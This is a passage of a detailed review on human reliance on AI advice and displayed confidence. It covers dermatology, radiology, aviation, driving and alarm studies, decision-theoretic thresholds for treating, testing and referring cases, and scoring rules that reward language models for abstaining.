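A larger study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors. The simplest display showed the AI's prediction and its confidence. The other three each added one kind of explanation: a heat map of the important areas, a set of similar images, or text written by a language model.

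The lay people judged whether each of 12 moles was a melanoma, with help from an AI that was right on 10. The table shows how many percentage points each display added to their unaided accuracy.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

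Displays that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. The written explanation was best overall only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Compared with the plain confidence score, it made people do 4.8 points better on the ten correct predictions and 6.5 points worse on the two wrong ones. The two displays are equally good if an error the AI causes counts as nearly four times as bad as one it prevents, and the plain score is better if the ratio is higher. Someone who talks a patient out of a correct suspicion of melanoma might well weigh errors that way. Most of the improvement across the displays also came from preventing people from calling harmless moles melanomas, which is a less dangerous mistake than missing a melanoma.

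The doctors had a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, choosing from hundreds of skin diseases. Alone, they put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time, and the AI's help raised this by 21.5 points. The gain was 25.8 points with the plain confidence score and 17.7 with the written explanation, the reverse of the order among lay people, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, *MIT News*) reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction, but their display also included the AI's confidence. No group saw a prediction without confidence, so the study can't show what the confidence score contributed for either doctors or lay people.

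Xu and colleagues also report that wrong predictions had almost no effect on the doctors' accuracy, and conclude that the doctors were resilient. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the task was hard and bad advice can lower accuracy only when a doctor would otherwise have been right. Each doctor saw about 2.5 wrong predictions. If the doctors were right on those photographs as rarely as on the others, all 153 together had only about 44 right answers to lose. About half of the doctors saw the AI's prediction before giving any answer, so a switch away from a correct diagnosis could have been observed in only about 22 cases. Many more doctors may have swapped one wrong diagnosis for another, which would not change their accuracy.

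Doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses did match their accuracy better with the written explanations than without AI (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08). Doctors who know when they are likely to be wrong can ask for a test or a second opinion, so this could be valuable even if their first diagnosis is no better.

### Citations as a sign of confidence

Citing a source can also make a chatbot's answer seem more certain. A doctor who sees a passage from a clinical guideline under the answer may take it as a reason to believe the answer, even though the passage may not indicate how likely the answer is to be right. The study of 46 physicians by Chanda and colleagues (August 2026) shows that reliance can closely follow this kind of signal. Their system, CORA, retrieves passages from guidelines and a dermatology textbook and uses them to answer questions. After answering alone, the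 physicians saw CORA's answer, rated whether each cited passage supported it, and then kept or changed their own answer.

As a signal, the citations were informative. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supporting citation, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. The physicians' reliance differed even more sharply:

| | A citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to |
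|---|---|---|
| Correct advice adopted | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Wrong advice resisted | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The fall in resistance from 92% to 35% is alarming. When CORA was wrong but a citation appeared to support it, physicians gave up a correct answer 15 times out of 23. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians often failed to notice when a passage was about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to settle the question.

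The same counts show that physicians also lost right answers by being sceptical of CORA. The table covers 219 disagreements in which either the physician or CORA was right. In the 75 where no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25 times. Physicians ended up with the right answer in 40 of these cases, 10 fewer than if they had always copied CORA. With an apparently supporting citation, they were right in 101 of 144 cases, and copying would have given them 121. By the standard that Guo, Wu and colleagues propose, physicians followed CORA too seldom in both groups. That doesn't make the 15 lost diagnoses harmless, but a warning that simply made physicians trust CORA less would probably have led to fewer right answers overall.

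These are associations, because the researchers did not randomly assign good citations to answers. The physicians judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the cited passage generously, while one who knew the answer was wrong could more easily see that the passage didn't support it. In both cases, the physician's prior knowledge would explain both the rating and the final decision. The resistance rates are also imprecise. When the citation appeared to support the answer, the 95% interval ran from 17% to 53%.

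Chanda and colleagues propose testing whether citations cause the change by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only cover the same topic, and with no passages. They cite one experiment that suggests citations can have an effect regardless of their content. Lay people in that experiment reported more trust in a chatbot's answers when these came with citations, even when the researchers had picked the citations at random.

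### What experience changes

Experienced doctors seem to resist wrong advice better than beginners, but far from perfectly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

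| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that measured only those cases would see little reason to give beginners extra support. When the suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time. If the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder, some of the drop might have occurred without any advice, but that would not explain why the groups were so close on the mammograms with correct suggestions.

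Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. The students relied more on the AI than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. The study also classed participants as "deferential" if they got wrong every case that the AI got wrong, and found that they had been less accurate before seeing any advice. Zewe quotes Xu as saying that the people who could benefit most are often those most likely to be led astray. This is plausible, but the definition partly guarantees the result, because people with little skill tend to get those cases wrong even without the AI's advice. A better measure of deference would be the share of people who abandoned a correct first answer.

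In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, people with more professional experience relied less on the AI, which the researchers warn may lead them to underuse accurate advice. Experience may raise one of the two reliance rates, resistance, while lowering the other, adoption. Whether that is good for patients depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the expert.

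An experienced dermatologist can compare "melanoma, 87%" with what the mole looks like, but a beginner may have little except the number to go on. Displayed confidence therefore needs to be most reliable for the people least able to check it. In the spinal-tuberculosis study, the uncertainty map raised trust by 0.9 points among residents and by 0.4 among the most senior physicians. With only three physicians at each level, the difference may be due more to the individuals than to their experience. If it is real, the larger increase among residents would be good only where the outlines warranted more trust.

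### From vignettes to patients

No patient's care depended on the answers in these experiments, and their differences from clinical practice don't all affect the results in the same direction.

To study how doctors respond to wrong advice, researchers include a lot of it. The advice was wrong in half of the cases in the Lahore trial and for 12 of the last 40 mammograms. If the results are available separately for right and wrong advice, a hospital can reweight them to match its own AI's accuracy, as in the calculation for the Lahore cues. But reweighting assumes that the frequency of errors doesn't change how doctors respond to each piece of advice. Doctors may stay alert if they see a wrong suggestion every few minutes but stop checking if they see one only once a month. In that case, the experiments would understate how often doctors follow wrong advice when they receive it.

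Time pressure could have a similar effect. The Lahore protocol allowed about 75 minutes for six cases, or more than 12 minutes each, which gives a doctor plenty of time to think about a red light. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure increased the influence of the AI's advice on people's final judgements. A hurried doctor might find a traffic light even more useful, or might follow the advice without looking at the light.

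Vignettes also leave out information that could help doctors correct the AI. The doctors in Xu and colleagues' study had only a photograph, without the patient's age or history, and couldn't examine the skin. In the radiology experiment, clinical history improved readings, but AI probabilities did not. Doctors seeing a real patient would often know something the AI doesn't, which would give them better grounds for rejecting its advice when it is wrong.

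There is less evidence from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA in actual care. A classifier did no better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that doctors weren't directly adopting the AI's content.

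This comparison suggests that doctors didn't copy the AI's advice wholesale, but it could miss rare errors. If doctors accepted one dangerous suggestion in every hundred consultations, their notes overall would look almost the same as other doctors' notes. The comparison also can't distinguish doctors who resisted bad advice from doctors who ignored good advice, since both would write the same notes as they would have without the advice.

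Vignettes are probably more reliable for comparing two displays than for estimating how often doctors will be misled, because both groups in a trial face the same artificial conditions. The comparison could still fail if a display loses its effect with daily use, as Bo and colleagues fear disclaimers will. A trial in working clinics could show the AI's confidence to some doctors, hide it from others, and count the correct diagnoses that each group gained and lost. With a good AI, the errors that matter most would be rare, so the trial would need many patients, and screening programmes are one of the few places with enough patients.

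## Simulator studies of pilots, drivers and alarm operators

Emergencies are rare in cockpits and control rooms, as serious AI errors are in good clinics. Human-factors researchers therefore used simulators, which can produce an emergency every few minutes without endangering anyone. Much of the research on displayed confidence began with these simulator studies, decades before chatbots. The automation was simpler than today's AI, but participants often had to decide within seconds while doing another task.

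### Pilots in simulated ice

Ice can make an aircraft's wing or tail stall, which means it suddenly loses lift. Recovering from a tail stall takes nearly the opposite actions from recovering from a wing stall, so acting on a wrong diagnosis can make things worse. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an early experiment in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display, which described the problem, and nine had a command display, which showed them what to do. Accurate information from either display helped. Pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid, especially if they had the command display.

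One remedy is to tell pilots when the aid is likely to be wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with advice from a neural network. Half of the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability of 70%, so they had one number for every case, as with the invented Model A. The other half saw the network's confidence, continually updated, so they could tell which advice to doubt.

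Pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, adds that the pilots with the fixed figure made twice as many errors. They followed wrong advice more often, especially when their workload was high.

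Few of the later online experiments found as clear a benefit. One likely reason is that the pilots had information the aid lacked. They could feel and see how the aircraft responded, so when they doubted the advice, they had other evidence to act on. In the income-prediction experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people who doubted the model could only rely on their own guess, which was usually worse.

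It is less clear how much attention the display took. The pilots also had to watch for an equipment failure, which happened once per session, and everyone in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display added no burden. Price objects that a task everyone fails can't reveal a difference between the groups.

Price also tested whether the benefit extended to consumers choosing a prescription drug plan with a decision aid. None of the confidence displays, which included facial expressions, changed trust or performance compared with no display. Participants learned after each choice how well the aid had performed, and Price suspects they may have relied on its record instead of its displayed confidence.

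### False alarms at high confidence

*The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) reports an apparently harmful effect of displayed confidence. In the study, 41 students searched for an enemy target in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. An aid then gave its confidence that a target was present, and this confidence matched how often targets were present. The table covers the clearer images. Its last column is the published rate multiplied by the number of images without a target.

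| Aid's confidence | Images with a target (of 24) | False alarm rate | False alarms per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 12 | 36% | 4.3 |
| 25% | 6 | 26% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 12 | 40% | 4.8 |
| 75% | 18 | 63% | 3.8 |

The false alarm rate rose, but the number of false alarms didn't. The rate is a share of the images without a target, and there were only six of those at 75% confidence. Spain and Bliss see the rising rate as a cost of showing confidence and compare it to automation bias, but people should be more willing to report a target when one is more likely to be there. If anything, participants seem to have used the displayed confidence too little. At 75% confidence they were right on about 70% of the images, so they would have done slightly better by reporting a target every time.

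More worryingly, the aid's description affected how many targets the students reported. Half of them read that the aid was highly advanced and half that it was obsolete, although its advice was equally good. On the blurrier images, when the displayed confidence was 50%, the first group reported about 16 targets and the second about 13.

### Drivers who may have to take over

Drivers have even less time than pilots to interpret a number. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviewed studies of how long drivers take to regain control from an automated car. The studies' mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. This average is hardly long enough to read a percentage and think about it, so a confidence display has to prepare the driver before the emergency.

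Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested a confidence display with 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated automated car in snow. One group saw seven bars on the instrument panel that showed how well the car could handle the conditions. These drivers took over faster than the other group when they had to, even though they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less, which was probably appropriate because it was having trouble in the snow.

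A later simulator study, *Automation Transparency*, also found that displaying uncertainty led to safer takeovers. Drivers changed where they looked as the car's uncertainty changed. But the visual display increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks, which Helldin's drivers had seemed to manage better. Part of the advantage of an automated car is that the driver can do other things, and a display that needs constant watching reduces that advantage.

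### Telling soldiers how reliable a device is

Experiments on identifying friend and foe suggest that overall reliability is worth showing, although the pilots with the fixed 70% figure might suggest otherwise. In the simulated system, a soldier's rifle sends a laser query and a friendly soldier's helmet replies. No reply could mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friend without a working transponder. Similarly, when an AI finds nothing on a scan, it may have missed something.

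Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied how people use this imperfect signal. According to Bryant's summary in *Combat Identification (15au)* (2009), participants had difficulty estimating the system's reliability from experience, but they trusted and relied on the system appropriately once the researchers told them its true reliability.

The team judged reliance by comparing how readily participants fired with how readily they should have. Signal detection theory gives the standard. Let the strength of the visual evidence be how many times more typical a figure's appearance is of an enemy than of a friend. Leaving civilians aside, a soldier who gets no reply should fire only if this strength exceeds

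$$\beta = \frac{P(\text{friend} \mid \text{no reply})}{P(\text{enemy} \mid \text{no reply})} \times \frac{\text{cost of shooting a friend}}{\text{cost of sparing an enemy}}$$

Suppose that shooting a friend is ten times as bad as sparing an enemy. If 20% of the figures that don't reply are friends, $\beta$ is 2.5. If a third are friends, $\beta$ is 5, and the soldier needs twice as much evidence before shooting. Someone who doesn't know the device's reliability can't set this standard correctly. An overall reliability figure can therefore correct how readily people act, but it can't help them identify the cases in which the device is wrong.

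In a follow-up experiment, participants relied on the system more appropriately when one graphic showed both its identification and its reliability than when the two appeared separately. They were also better at telling friends from enemies when the graphic dimmed as reliability fell.

### Why operators ignore alarms

An alarm usually shows no confidence, but operators soon learn how often it is right. When hazards are rare, even a very accurate alarm is usually wrong. Suppose that a hazard occurs in 1 of every 1,000 monitoring periods, and that an alarm catches 99% of hazards and sounds falsely in 2% of safe periods. In 100,000 periods, there are 100 hazards and the alarm catches 99. It also sounds in 2% of the 99,900 safe periods, or 1,998 times. The share of alarms that are true is

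$$\frac{99}{99 + 1{,}998} = 4.7\%$$

When there are about 20 false alarms for every true one, an operator who stops responding isn't being careless about the evidence. Engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1% to make half the alarms true without missing more hazards.

Ignoring the alarm may still be a bad decision. If a check takes a minute and a missed hazard could kill someone, making 21 checks to find each real hazard is worthwhile. But people often answer alarms in rough proportion to how often they are true, which psychologists call probability matching. An operator who did this here would answer about 1 alarm in 21 and miss 94 of the 99 hazards the alarm detected. Matching makes little sense when nothing distinguishes one alarm from another, because if one is worth answering, they all are.

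Response rates can rise sharply as alarms become more reliable. In an experiment at the Technische Universität Berlin, the share of participants who answered nearly every alarm was 8% when half of the alarms were true and 90% when nine in ten were true.

### Alarms that signal "possible" and "probable"

A likelihood alarm grades alerts by how likely a hazard is, such as amber for possible and red for probable. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea in 1988. Participants did a tracking task while watching four numbers for a signal, and a simulated monitoring system showed them how likely a signal was. The likelihood display could improve how people divided their attention without necessarily adding to the load on it. The experiment had only four participants, so it is limited evidence.

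Researchers in Berlin later ran a larger experiment with 60 people, who monitored containers in a simulated chemical plant while doing sums to order supplies. Some participants saw every alert as a red alarm. Others saw the same alerts split into 52 amber warnings and 16 red alarms per 100 containers. When participants couldn't check whether an alert was true, those with one type of alarm answered 67% of alerts, while those with two levels answered 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the amber warnings. The group with two levels also made fewer wrong decisions and got more of their sums right.

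Most of that gain probably came from fewer needless repairs rather than fewer missed faults. In a very similar system the team tested later, about 43% of all alerts and 29% of amber warnings were real. If the same was true here, both groups ignored about 10 real faults per 100 containers, while needless repairs fell from about 26 to 13. The missed faults had moved into the amber level, where people ignored most warnings.

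When participants could check the containers first, both groups made few mistakes. People with the single alarm checked 92% of alerts, while people with the two-level alarm checked 92% of amber warnings but 37% of red alarms. Checking less often left the two-level group more time for the other task, which may be the most dependable advantage of a graded alarm.

The later experiment compared four designs and gave its 60 students no way to check the alerts. This time the students also learned how often each kind of alert had been right.

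| Design | Share of alerts that were real | How people mostly responded |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, low threshold | 43% | Answered some |
| One alarm, high threshold | 69% | Answered all |
| Two alert levels | 88% and 29% | Answered nearly all of the upper level and some of the lower |
| Three alert levels | 88%, 50% and 18% | Answered nearly all of the top level, split on the middle one and ignored the bottom one |

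People missed the fewest faults with the single high-threshold alarm, although the alarm itself missed the most. By a rough calculation from the published figures, it missed about 7 of 30 faults, compared with about 1 for the low-threshold alarm. But people responded every time it went off, which more than made up for the faults it missed.

This is a good argument against assuming that a more sensitive alarm is safer. It is weaker as a recommendation for real plants, because 30% of the containers were faulty. If faults were rarer, a much smaller share of the same alarm's alerts would be true, and people might start ignoring it as well. Designers also have a reason to avoid high thresholds, since they may be blamed for a hazard their alarm missed, while the operator is blamed for ignoring an alarm.

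Rare hazards are a problem for graded alarms too. Suppose the alarm in the 1-in-1,000 example gets a second, higher threshold, and 85 of the 100 hazards and 0.05% of safe periods pass it.

| Level | Alerts | Real hazards | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probable" | 135 | 85 | 63% |
| "Possible" | 1,962 | 14 | 0.7% |

Operators would have good reason to take "probable" alerts seriously, but they would probably stop looking at "possible" ones within days. They would then miss the 14 hazards among the nearly 2,000 "possible" alerts unless someone had time to check them all.

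Wickens and Colcombe (2007), however, found no clear advantage from graded alerts. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, they gave student pilots traffic alerts with different thresholds and numbers of levels. The Berlin researchers question whether this was a fair test, because the levels reflected the distance between aircraft rather than the probability of a conflict.

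### What carries over to medicine

The alarm results apply most directly to hospitals, because hospital monitors have the same base-rate problem. Only about 1% to 20% of healthcare alarms are informative, depending on the application. A high alarm threshold may also be safer for patients than for aircraft when a condition develops gradually, because it would delay the alarm rather than prevent it. This advantage wouldn't extend to a patient whose heart stops without warning.

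A doctor reading a scan can usually respond to low confidence by looking again, but a driver with three seconds to react can't. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), an experiment on breast cancer diagnosis, low AI confidence reduced people's trust in the AI and agreement with it, and they took longer to reach a diagnosis. The paper compares this to the finding that pilots shown updated confidence followed advice less blindly. The extra time is a drawback in a busy clinic, but it gives the doctor a chance to find any error.

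Emergency medicine is more like flying an aircraft. When researchers showed pilots two prototype aids for choosing where to divert a flight, the pilots wanted a system they could be sure of and were unwilling to work out during an emergency how far to trust it. A resuscitation team might well feel the same. For such work, the driving studies suggest showing how well the system is performing before anyone needs its advice.

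The pilots in the icing study were also instructors, and they flew 28 approaches with the aid. Few doctors get to practise with their software on dozens of cases, including some it gets wrong. A hospital could arrange such practice without a simulator by using old cases whose diagnoses are known.

Feedback is the hardest thing to reproduce. A pilot finds out within seconds whether a recovery is working, and the pilots who saw updated confidence used this feedback to reverse their first response. An anaesthetist can do much the same by watching a patient's blood pressure after giving a drug. Dermatologists rarely get the quick feedback that helped people correct for misleading confidence in the experiment by Li and Steyvers. For its doctors to learn this way, a clinic would have to trace what happened to its patients, including those whom the doctor and the AI both considered healthy, and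 report the outcomes to the doctors.

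## What decision theory says a threshold should be

The soldier in the friend-or-foe experiments needed to know how likely a silent figure was to be an enemy, and how bad each of the two mistakes would be. A clinic that uses AI needs the same two kinds of information, but the AI's output supplies only the probability. Decision theory combines the probability with how bad each mistake would be to give a rule for acting. Because mistakes are worse in some decisions than in others, the thresholds differ too.

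### When to treat

Pauker and Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in 1975. Let $p$ be the probability that a patient has a disease, $B$ the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and $H$ the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Compared with doing nothing, treatment gains $B$ with probability $p$ and loses $H$ with probability $1-p$. It is worthwhile when

$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

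If $H$ is 1 and $B$ is 9, the action threshold is 10%. If ten patients at exactly that risk are all treated, one gains 9 and the other nine lose 1 each, so the total benefit equals the total harm.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives an example that fits these numbers. A drug prevents one in ten heart attacks but gives 1% of the people who take it a side effect as bad as a heart attack, such as a stroke. Someone who would otherwise have a heart attack gets a 10% chance of avoiding it and a 1% chance of the side effect, a net benefit of 9 percentage points. Anyone else gets only the 1% risk. The drug is therefore worth taking when the risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If a better drug prevented one in five heart attacks, $B$ would be 19 and the threshold would fall to 5%, even though the disease and the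 AI predicting it had not changed.

$B$ is the benefit of acting on a diagnosis, which can be small even when the diagnosis is right. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* describes a trial in which doctors detected a rise in an ovarian cancer marker earlier and started chemotherapy earlier, but patients did not live longer. If the benefit is zero, the formula gives a threshold of 100%, so no amount of confidence in the AI's finding would justify acting on it.

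Thresholds in medicine range from very low to nearly 100%. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain of lung cancer before giving chemotherapy (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*).

The threshold that produces the fewest errors does not necessarily cause the least harm. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) show this in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, using a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. By their estimates, 95% of women with a missed cancer die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of those whose cancer is found. Surgery on a benign tumour seriously harms 5% of patients. $B$ is therefore 80 and $H$ is 5, which puts the threshold at about 6%. The table applies the model's published accuracy to 1,000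 women, 410 of whom have cancer. The last column counts the additional deaths and severe illnesses that the errors would cause.

| Threshold | Missed cancers | Needless operations | Total errors | Women seriously harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8 | 230 | 238 | 18 |
| 31% (fewest errors) | 49 | 89 | 138 | 44 |
| 50% | 98 | 59 | 157 | 82 |

The 6% threshold produces the most errors but does by far the least harm. A system that acts only when "cancer" is its more probable answer uses the 50% threshold.

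The formula also implies that a threshold of $t$ makes sense only if failing to act on a real case is $(1-t)/t$ times as bad as acting needlessly. Young and colleagues flagged moles as possible melanomas at 20.9%, which implies a ratio of about 4. They chose that threshold to match dermatologists' detection rate with a poorly calibrated model, so we can't infer much from it about how they would weigh the harms. As a weighing of harms, a ratio of 4 looks too low, since Vickers and colleagues think a threshold below 2% or 3% might be plausible for a skin biopsy, which would imply a ratio of more than 30.

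### When to test first

Doctors can often do another test before deciding whether to treat. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, showed that this option replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test and act on the result between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one.

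Take a harmless test that detects 90% of people with the disease and gives a false positive for 20% of those without it, and keep $H=1$ and $B=9$. Testing is better than doing nothing if

$$0.9 \times 9p - 0.2(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 2.4\%$$

Compared with treating at once, testing spares 80% of the healthy people an unnecessary treatment but leaves 10% of the sick untreated. It is the better choice if

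$$0.8(1-p) - 0.1 \times 9p > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p < 47\%$$

A positive result raises a probability of 2.4% to exactly 10%, the original threshold, and a negative result lowers a probability of 47% to exactly 10%. Outside this range, testing is pointless because neither result could change the decision. If the test did a tenth as much harm as a needless treatment, the range would shrink to 3.6–41%.

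An AI's estimate that a patient's risk is 25% is therefore useful, even though 25% is far from certainty. The doctor should use this test if it is available and otherwise treat the patient.

### When to refer the case to a person

A referral threshold applies the same reasoning to the AI's confidence in its answer. In 1970, Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify something. If an error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of $c$, the system should answer only when its confidence is above $1-c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example $c = 0.2$, which gives a threshold of 80%.

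In a clinic, declining usually means that a person takes over, and that person can also be wrong. Let a wrong answer cost $L$ and a review cost $r$, and let the reviewer be right with probability $q$. If the AI's answer has probability $p$ of being right, relying on it has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$. Referring the case costs $r + (1-q)L$. The AI should keep the case when

$$(1-p)L < r + (1-q)L, \quad\text{or}\quad p > q - \frac{r}{L}$$

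If one error is as bad as having to do 50 reviews, the confidence threshold is 98% with a perfect reviewer and 93% with one who is right 95% of the time.

A fallible reviewer lowers the threshold because a review no longer removes the risk of an error. At 96% confidence, for example, relying on the AI has an expected cost of 4% of 50, or 2. Review by a perfect reviewer would cost 1, so the case should go to review. If the reviewer is right only 95% of the time, the expected cost of review is 1 plus 5% of 50, or 3.5, so relying on the AI is better. Some methods leave this out. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), for instance, assumes perfect reviewers for simplicity. In this example, that assumption would send every case between 93% and 98% confidence to review, although relying on the AI would cost less.

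The lower threshold doesn't make the AI safer. At 93% confidence it still gets 7 answers in 100 wrong. The formula shows only that paying for this particular reviewer wouldn't reduce the total cost. A hospital with overworked reviewers could use the formula to justify automating more cases when it would do better to hire more staff.

The cost of a review can also vary with the number of cases waiting, because each review delays the others, and *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay. If a long queue raised the cost of a review from 1 to 3, the threshold for a perfect reviewer would drop from 98% to 94%. The same scan could then get a second look when the queue is short but not when it is long. That may be efficient, but it would be hard to defend to a patient whose cancer was missed on a busy day.

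### When the reviewer and the AI make the same mistakes

A reviewer's average accuracy can be misleading because the AI refers the cases that are hard for it, and these are often hard for people too, as Zhang and colleagues found in the income predictions. Say the reviewer is right 95% of the time overall, but only 75% of the time on cases where the AI's confidence is 80%. Using the overall figure puts the threshold at 93%, so the AI would refer these cases, but using the 75% figure puts it at 73%, so the AI should keep them. For 100 such cases, the AI's 20 errors would cost 1,000, while the reviewer's 25 errors and the reviews themselves would cost 1,350.

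So $q$ should be the reviewer's accuracy on cases like the one in question. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove the equivalent rule for two classifiers, in which the first passes a case to the second when the second's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the penalty for using the second. A threshold on the first classifier's confidence alone is as good as this rule if the cases where that classifier is least confident are also those where the second has the biggest advantage.

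Jitkrittum and colleagues describe situations where that condition can fail. The second classifier may be a specialist that is excellent on some cases and poor on the rest. In a clinic, the reviewer might be an expert on skin cancer who knows little about tropical infections, so low confidence about an infection would be a bad reason to send that person the case. The correct labels may also be partly random, so that nobody can do better than chance. A badly blurred photograph is a similar problem, and the clinic should retake it before asking for a second opinion.

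A hospital can account for all of this by measuring how accurate its reviewers are at each level of AI confidence. Agarwal and colleagues did so in their fact-checking experiment, and this rule gives their threshold of just under 70% if reviews are treated as free. During the measurement, reviewers should work as they would in practice, because seeing a wrong AI answer can make people more likely to give it themselves.

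### Different thresholds for different answers

The referral formula treats all errors as equally costly, but wrongly answering "nevus" is usually much worse than wrongly answering "melanoma". *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) points out that a single confidence threshold can't reflect this difference. Say that a missed melanoma costs 50, a needless biopsy costs 5, and a review by a perfect reviewer costs 1. The best course then depends on the probability of melanoma:

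| Probability of melanoma | What the AI would show | Cheapest course |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | "Nevus", above 98% | No biopsy, no review |
| 2% to 80% | Anything from "nevus, 98%" to "melanoma, 80%" | Review |
| Above 80% | "Melanoma", above 80% | Biopsy without review |

"Nevus, 97%" therefore needs review and "melanoma, 85%" doesn't, although the AI is more confident in the first answer. The table has the same three zones as Pauker and Kassirer's rule because a human reviewer is, in effect, another test. A reviewer who was right 95% of the time would narrow the middle zone to about 2.6–52%.

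Whether referral is worthwhile can also depend on the reviewer's accuracy. In the environmental case study in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral*, the predicted break-even accuracy was 93%, and the measured value was between 90% and 95%. If reviewers only have time for some cases, they should take those with the largest expected savings, which may not be those with the lowest confidence.

### Telling a language model when to answer

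A chatbot can say "I don't know" instead of answering, but most tests of language models don't reward it for doing so. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On such a test, a model that guesses someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while a model that admits it doesn't know has no chance. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring encourages models to make up plausible answers.

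They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and scoring it to match. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$. The table shows how the penalty grows and what it does to two answers of different confidence.

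| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 80% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 99 | −19.0 | −4.0 |

(The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

This is Chow's rule written as an exam score. In the example with a perfect reviewer, a right answer from the AI earns 1 point for the review it saves, and a wrong answer loses 49 points, which is how much worse the error is than a review. A penalty of 49 gives the same 98% threshold as before.

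Kalai and colleagues offer these thresholds for exams, not as safety standards. They say the ideal penalty would reflect real-world harm, but that this depends on the problem, the application and the users. They accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds for an exam as long as the instructions state them, but a hospital would still have to work out its own.

Stating the threshold also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. The scoring creates an incentive, but as Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, it doesn't give the model its true chance of being right. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with a stated threshold of 75%. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction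 in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. Larger models seem to respond better. Moon reports that the four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues declined more often as the threshold rose, though at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had declined every question.

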